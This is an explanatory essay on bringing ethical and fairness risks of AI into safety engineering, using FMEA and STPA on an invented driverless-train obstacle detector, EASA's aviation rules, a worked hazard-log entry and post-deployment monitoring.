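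Giving designers a list of concerns may not be enough to get them resolved. Europe's Rail's *Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2025) examines software meant to run trains without a driver. In an earlier project, safety analysts had identified hazards in the same design, passed their findings to the designers and had little further contact with them. The designers dealt with only some of the problems, and others were still open in the next version of the specification. Both groups were working on physical safety, so an ethics board that sends its concerns to the same designers has little reason to expect a better response.

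Ethical and physical risks also affect each other. A sharper camera helps a train detect children on the track, but it also makes people in the gardens beside the line easier to recognise. If one team handles collisions and another handles privacy, each may approve a change that makes the other's problem worse.

The argument for a separate review is that hazard analysis can make a system safer but can't establish whether anyone should build it. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Engineers could make it slightly safer without answering the objection that nobody should automate that classification.

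A greater worry is that safety staff would treat people's rights as routine paperwork. An engineer who has to close hundreds of log entries before a deadline knows how to assess a brake, but may be tempted to close "loss of dignity" with a note that staff will receive training. The usual severity scales make this more likely. Europe's Rail uses four classes: several deaths, at least one death, injuries only, and a possible minor injury, which it calls "insignificant". A camera that filmed families in their gardens all day would injure nobody, so it would be rated "insignificant" at most.

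A separate review can also turn into paperwork. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment in some cases, but an organisation could complete one without changing the system. According to CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report from a Spanish consumer federation, the requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or insurance. These organisations may not find people who know how to do the assessment. In interviews by the EU's fundamental rights agency, FRA (2025), many people working with high-risk AI did not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically.

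It seems best to keep one log but divide the authority over it. An ethics group that includes people affected by the system would decide whether the project should go ahead, write a severity scale for harms to rights, and have to agree before anyone closes an entry about such harms. The safety team would track the entries, run the tests, and reopen an entry when the design changes. An engineer could then no longer close a privacy entry because nobody got hurt. The arrangement costs more, and the two groups may disagree, so the company has to decide in advance who breaks a deadlock.

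IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard on ethical concerns in system design, provides a procedure for the early part of this work. A team explores how people will use the system, collects and ranks the values at stake, turns them into "ethical value requirements", and treats threats to those values as risks to address in the design. The standard defines a process, so the team decides what level of each risk is acceptable.

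### Failure modes and effects analysis

Whoever keeps the log needs a way to find the hazards to record in it. From here on, the example is an invented obstacle detector for a driverless train. Its camera and software report people on the track, and the train then brakes.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system. Its multiplied ratings are unreliable, but the steps that come before the rating are useful on their own:

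1. **List the functions.** The detector has to report anyone on the track early enough for the train to stop.
2. **List the failure modes,** meaning the ways in which each function can go wrong.
3. **Describe the effect** of each failure.
4. **Find the cause.**
5. **List the controls** that would reveal the failure.
6. **Rate the failures and choose actions,** then repeat the analysis as the design develops.

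Europe's Rail used a similar bottom-up analysis for its driving software. For every output of every function, the analysts applied a fixed list of keywords and traced the effects of each failure from the function to the train and then to the railway. They left cameras and other sensors to another team, but the same keywords work for the hypothetical detector.

| Keyword | What the detector does | Possible effect |
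|---|---|---|
| Omission | Doesn't report a person on the track | The train hits the person at full speed |
| Commission | Reports a person who isn't there | The train brakes hard and standing passengers fall |
| Early | Reports someone who is still walking towards a crossing | The train stops when it didn't need to |
| Late | Reports a person after the last point at which the train could stop | The train hits the person at a lower speed |
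| Incorrect | Places the person on the neighbouring track | The train carries on |

The keywords help a team notice ordinary failures, but none of them reveals unfairness. "Omission" applies whether the person missed is an adult or a child, so a team finds the difference only if it also records whom each failure affects. Some of the people Rismani and colleagues interviewed wanted to add this step to the method.

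FMEA is also weak on harms that occur when a system works as intended. For example, a camera designed to film people in their gardens has no failure mode to list when it does so.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a four-step method that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses people want to avoid. It treats accidents as control problems. A controller, which can be software, a person or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. A command that is wrong for the situation can lead to harm even when no part has broken.

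1. **Define the losses.** The team lists the people with a stake in the system and what they value. For the train, the losses might be that someone dies, that children face more danger than adults, and that people beside the line lose their privacy.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The driving software commands the brakes, and the detector gives it feedback. One level up, managers tell engineers how sensitive the detector should be, and receive reports on delays.
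3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. **Work out loss scenarios,** which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

When the team applies the third step to the brakes, it finds much the same problems as it did with the FMEA keywords. But the team can apply this step to any command in the diagram, including "store the video", and so identify the privacy problem that FMEA missed. That command is unsafe if it continues too long, for instance when the company keeps footage of people's gardens for a year but needs it for only a day.

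The fourth step can identify causes inside the company. Suppose passengers complain about needless stops and managers ask the engineers to reduce them. The engineers raise the detection threshold, so the detector reports fewer small, faint shapes and misses more children. Managers get figures on delays every morning but none on missed children, so they conclude the change was a success. Every part of the train works as specified. To remove this hazard, the company has to change both the camera and the information its managers receive.

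STPA doesn't rate how likely a scenario is, so it can't supply a criterion or even an order of priority. Its results also depend heavily on the first step. If nobody mentions the people beside the line, their privacy won't appear among the losses, and the later steps are unlikely to add it.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 11 researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers about whether either method would help with social and ethical risks. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes. Participants talked through how they would apply the steps to a system they had assessed before.

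The participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring structure to work that lacked it. Many liked that STPA starts from people and their values, whereas FMEA seemed to leave out the social setting. But some found it hard to say where a machine-learning system ends, and one research scientist pointed out that you often can't tell whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely, which makes FMEA's ratings guesswork. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might have to hire a new type of person.

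These were first impressions from people without a background in safety engineering, and nobody carried out a full analysis. The study is good evidence that practitioners wanted a more systematic method, but weak evidence that either of these methods works. Rismani and colleagues cite a smaller, more pessimistic study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight practitioners and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine-learning systems.

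Some of the objections apply less to trains. Participants wondered how to analyse a general-purpose model with no defined use, whereas an obstacle detector has one use on known routes. Railway companies also have hazard analysts on staff already.

In 2023, several of the same researchers tried both methods on image-generating models. They examined how developers prepared the data, how the models worked with other models, and how people used them, and found social and ethical hazards as well as technical failures. These findings are better evidence than opinions about a tyre, but the researchers did the analysis themselves, without a product team's deadlines. The trial also couldn't show whether such an analysis reduces harm once a product is in use.

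### A wider definition of risk on the railways

Ladj and Boussif point out that the risk process in the rail standard EN 50126 focused on safety, but that engineers also use it for reliability, availability and maintainability by changing what counts as a risk. For example, the same process can deal with a train breakdown that injures nobody. Ladj and Boussif want to extend it in the same way to fairness, privacy and the other properties that people expect of trustworthy AI.

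They would apply the wider process at four levels. The last column of the table uses the invented detector.

| Level | What happens there | Example: fairness to children |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Managers set policies on AI and data, and track indicators | Managers receive a monthly figure for missed children |
| Application | The team identifies hazards in real operation and judges them against acceptance criteria | The train may fail to stop for a child only so often |
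| Component | Engineers pass the requirement on to the hardware and software together | The detector reports a child in time, including in rain |
| Model | Developers check the data and the trained network | The training images contain enough children, and tests report their miss rate separately |

Working at several levels prevents the common mistake of treating a good result for the network as a good result for the train. The network may detect children well in test images and still miss them through a dirty lens. Results at lower levels also have to inform decisions at higher ones. If the developers find that no network can detect a small child at the required distance, the team has to reconsider the train's speed.

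The comparison with reliability is limited. Engineers could fit reliability into a process designed for accidents because they can count breakdowns and minutes of delay, but calling dignity a risk doesn't give them anything to count.

The proposal is also untested. Ladj and Boussif recommend refining and validating it on obstacle detection and track inspection. They haven't settled whether the work belongs in a railway's safety management, its AI management or both.

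The analysis by Europe's Rail illustrates how the existing process works with automation. The analysts had to estimate the risk explicitly for most hazards, because they found no similar existing system and the codes of practice were mostly written for trains with drivers. They started with a limit based on the worst plausible accident, then relaxed it if something outside the driving software would prevent the accident or make it less likely.

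For example, if the software fails to hold the brakes at a station, the train may roll and kill a passenger who is getting off. The starting limit for such a failure is once in 10 million hours. But the train rolls only if the track slopes. If one station in ten is on a slope (an invented figure), the software can be allowed to fail ten times as often, or once in a million hours.

This method depends on existing protection. An independent system stops a speeding train, whatever the driving software does. But no older system compensates for a detector that misses children more often than adults, because noticing children was part of the driver's job. For many ethical hazards, even a team that had a starting limit would have no existing protection to justify relaxing it.

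### How aviation is turning ethics into rules

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has gone further than the railways in writing ethics into a safety process. The contents list of an EASA concept paper puts an "ethics-based assessment" in the same analysis as the safety and information security assessments, though the ethics assessment has its own objectives.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, for a three-month consultation. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026 EASA released a draft of the third issue of its concept paper, which is guidance rather than law. EASA (2026) was open for comment until 12 August. Earlier issues covered AI that assists people or works with them. The draft adds systems that operate with a person supervising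 remotely or not present at all, and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

EASA official David Waller described the ethical part in two presentations. His *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists the concept paper's eight ethics objectives: an overall ethics assessment, human attachment to the system, personal data, unfair bias, effects on society, environmental impact, gaps in competence, and loss of skills. EASA kept some of these and moved all or part of others elsewhere. For example, it moved overreliance on AI to the rules on human factors.

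For rulemaking, Waller, in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, presents the overall assessment and three more specific objectives:

- The manufacturer must avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, in both the data and the trained model.
- A system that cooperates with people must carry no risk of creating attachment, encouraging addictive behaviour or manipulating them.
- Such a system must not have "socially unacceptable characteristics".

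An inspector can check whether a manufacturer carried out the assessment and looked for bias in its data and its model. This improves on a principle, because a manufacturer that skipped the work would fail. But as Waller words them, none of the objectives has a measure or a criterion, so two inspectors could disagree about whether a 2% difference in error rates is "unfair". The objective on attachment requires "no risk", which is more than aviation demands even for catastrophic failures. In practice, inspectors will have to accept some risk of attachment and decide how much.

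Other ethical demands are still open questions. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) lists ethics and societal acceptance as one of four themes, covering fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence. The paper also suggests questions that regulators could ask manufacturers about safety evidence, data, the human role and monitoring, but no group of questions deals with ethics. The questions about the human role include who remains responsible when automation is advanced.

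EASA also tried to measure which uses of AI people in aviation find acceptable. It described uses such as monitoring a pilot's body for signs of stress or fatigue to 231 professionals, and asked how comfortable they felt, how far they trusted the system and whether they would accept it. The average was 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and at least 80% wanted regulation in every case for which Waller gives a figure. The survey helps to show which uses staff will resist. It is much less useful for judging fairness to passengers, because all the respondents worked in aviation.

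The specifications do not yet connect fully to the rest of aviation law. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that, according to EASA, a second proposal would link them to the existing rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this proposal would come in 2026. EASA's September paper lists the first proposal and the new draft guidance but not the second proposal, which had therefore probably not appeared by then.

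### One entry in a hazard log

The entry below is an example of a complete record for the invented obstacle detector. The train runs at up to 60 km/h on a line with several foot crossings, and the detector reports anyone on a crossing or waiting beside it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principle | Fairness: the train should protect children as well as adults |
| Harm | The train hits a child whom the detector missed |
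| Hazard | The train is 180 metres from a child on the track and the detector has not reported the child |
| Measure | The share of children whom the detector fails to report before the train is 180 metres away |
| Criterion | At most 1 in 1,000, from a risk limit set by the national safety authority |
| Owner | Jana Novak, operations manager, who can suspend driverless running without anyone's approval |
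| Test | 3,000 approaches to child-sized dummies without a miss, in the line's usual mix of light and weather |
| Monitoring | Sensors at the crossings count children, and staff compare the count with the train's reports every month |
| Trigger for withdrawal | One missed child on the track ahead of a train, or 12 missed children at the crossings in a month. Drivers then take over |

The 180 metres comes from the stopping distance. At 60 km/h the train covers 16.7 metres a second. If the software and brakes take two seconds to respond, it travels 33 metres before it slows. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 139 metres, for a total of 172 metres.

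The criterion starts from a decision by the authority, which permits at most one child's death in 1,000 years on this line because of a missed detection. Suppose that two children a year are on the track ahead of a train, that half of those the detector misses get clear in time, and that every collision is fatal. The permitted miss rate is then:

0.001 ÷ (2 × 0.5 × 1) = 0.001

Adults would have their own entry, with a limit derived in the same way.

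By the 3/n rule, the operator needs 3,000 approaches without a miss. It would take 1,500 years to encounter real children that many times, so the team has to use dummies, which takes 100 days at 30 runs a day. The dummies should differ in size, clothing and posture, because 3,000 runs past the same red coat would show only that the detector can recognise that coat. If the developers retrain the network, the owner has to reopen the entry.

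Suppose the sensors at the crossings count 5,000 children a month and the trigger is set at 12 misses in a month. A detector exactly at its limit would miss five children a month on average. It would miss 12 or more by chance in about one month in 180, causing a false alarm roughly once every 15 years. If the miss rate rose to four in 1,000, the alarm would almost certainly come within the first month. If the rate only doubled, the alarm would typically take about three months. A lower trigger would catch the change sooner but would more often take the train out of driverless service unnecessarily.

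The log should record two weaknesses in the monitoring. Children waiting at a crossing are easier to detect than a child climbing through a fence elsewhere, so the monthly figure may overstate the detector's performance where it matters most. The sensors at the crossings may also miss some of the same children that the train's detector misses, so someone should check a sample by hand.

The sensors create another hazard if they include cameras, because the operator then films thousands of children a month. This hazard needs its own entry, perhaps with a requirement to delete the images as soon as staff have made the comparison. If both entries are in a single log, the same people would see them and could look for a sensor that counts children without recording their faces.

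### What happens after deployment

Few developers seem to keep the kind of record that the monthly comparison requires. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how developers put ethical principles into practice in working systems. One of these studies examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers regularly logged training results and system performance but rarely logged fairness measures or results for subgroups, so an auditor could seldom find these results even when a team had the tools to measure fairness.

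Another study in the review covered 53,925 open-source repositories and found that tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for monitoring a model after its release. The reviewers attribute this to developers adopting tools that help them immediately and resisting those that require them to rebuild their system. Railways, unlike open-source projects, have legal duties to monitor safety, so these findings can't show what a train operator would do. They do suggest that an operator shouldn't expect its AI supplier to have fairness records ready.

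Most proposed monitoring methods check for drift, a change in the data that a model receives. The software compares recent inputs with earlier ones and raises an alert if they differ too much. This is easy to do because nobody has to know the right answers, but drift is not a reliable sign of harm. The first snow of winter changes every image but may not cause any misses. Overall statistics can also hide a change that affects only children, so monitoring for fairness has to measure each group separately.

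Nirujan and colleagues report that teams that receive frequent alerts with no clear meaning lose trust in them and sometimes switch the monitoring off. One proposal is to trace each change to its likely source, so that staff can distinguish a broken camera from a change in the weather. It also helps if teams agree beforehand on how to respond to an alert, as they do when they set the trigger in the log.

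Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. If a hospital's software predicts that a patient will deteriorate and doctors step in, nobody can tell whether the prediction was correct. A train that brakes for a person on the track creates the same problem, because the person might have moved away in time. The operator can therefore count the people the system failed to detect but not the deaths that braking prevented.

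In several of the reviewed designs, software enforces the rules automatically by blocking the release of a new model unless the required evidence is present and meets the limits. For the train, this would keep a retrained network out of service until it had passed the test with child-sized dummies. An automatic block is harder to ignore than a written procedure, but it only checks what somebody has translated into a rule. The reviewers found no systematic way to translate broad principles into such rules, so the difficulty Mittelstadt described in 2019 remains.

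The evidence for all these methods is thin. Most of the studies present a design, a prototype or a limited trial, and few follow a system through long-term use in production. The studies pay relatively little attention to human oversight and none to environmental impact. The boundaries of the topic are also unclear, since the two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include.

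The review's best example of monitoring in real use is a registry run by the American College of Radiology, which compares the output of imaging software at several healthcare facilities with radiologists' reports. A language model extracts the diagnosis from each report, and staff at the facility investigate when it differs from the software's output. The language model can extract the wrong diagnosis, so someone has to check its results as well.
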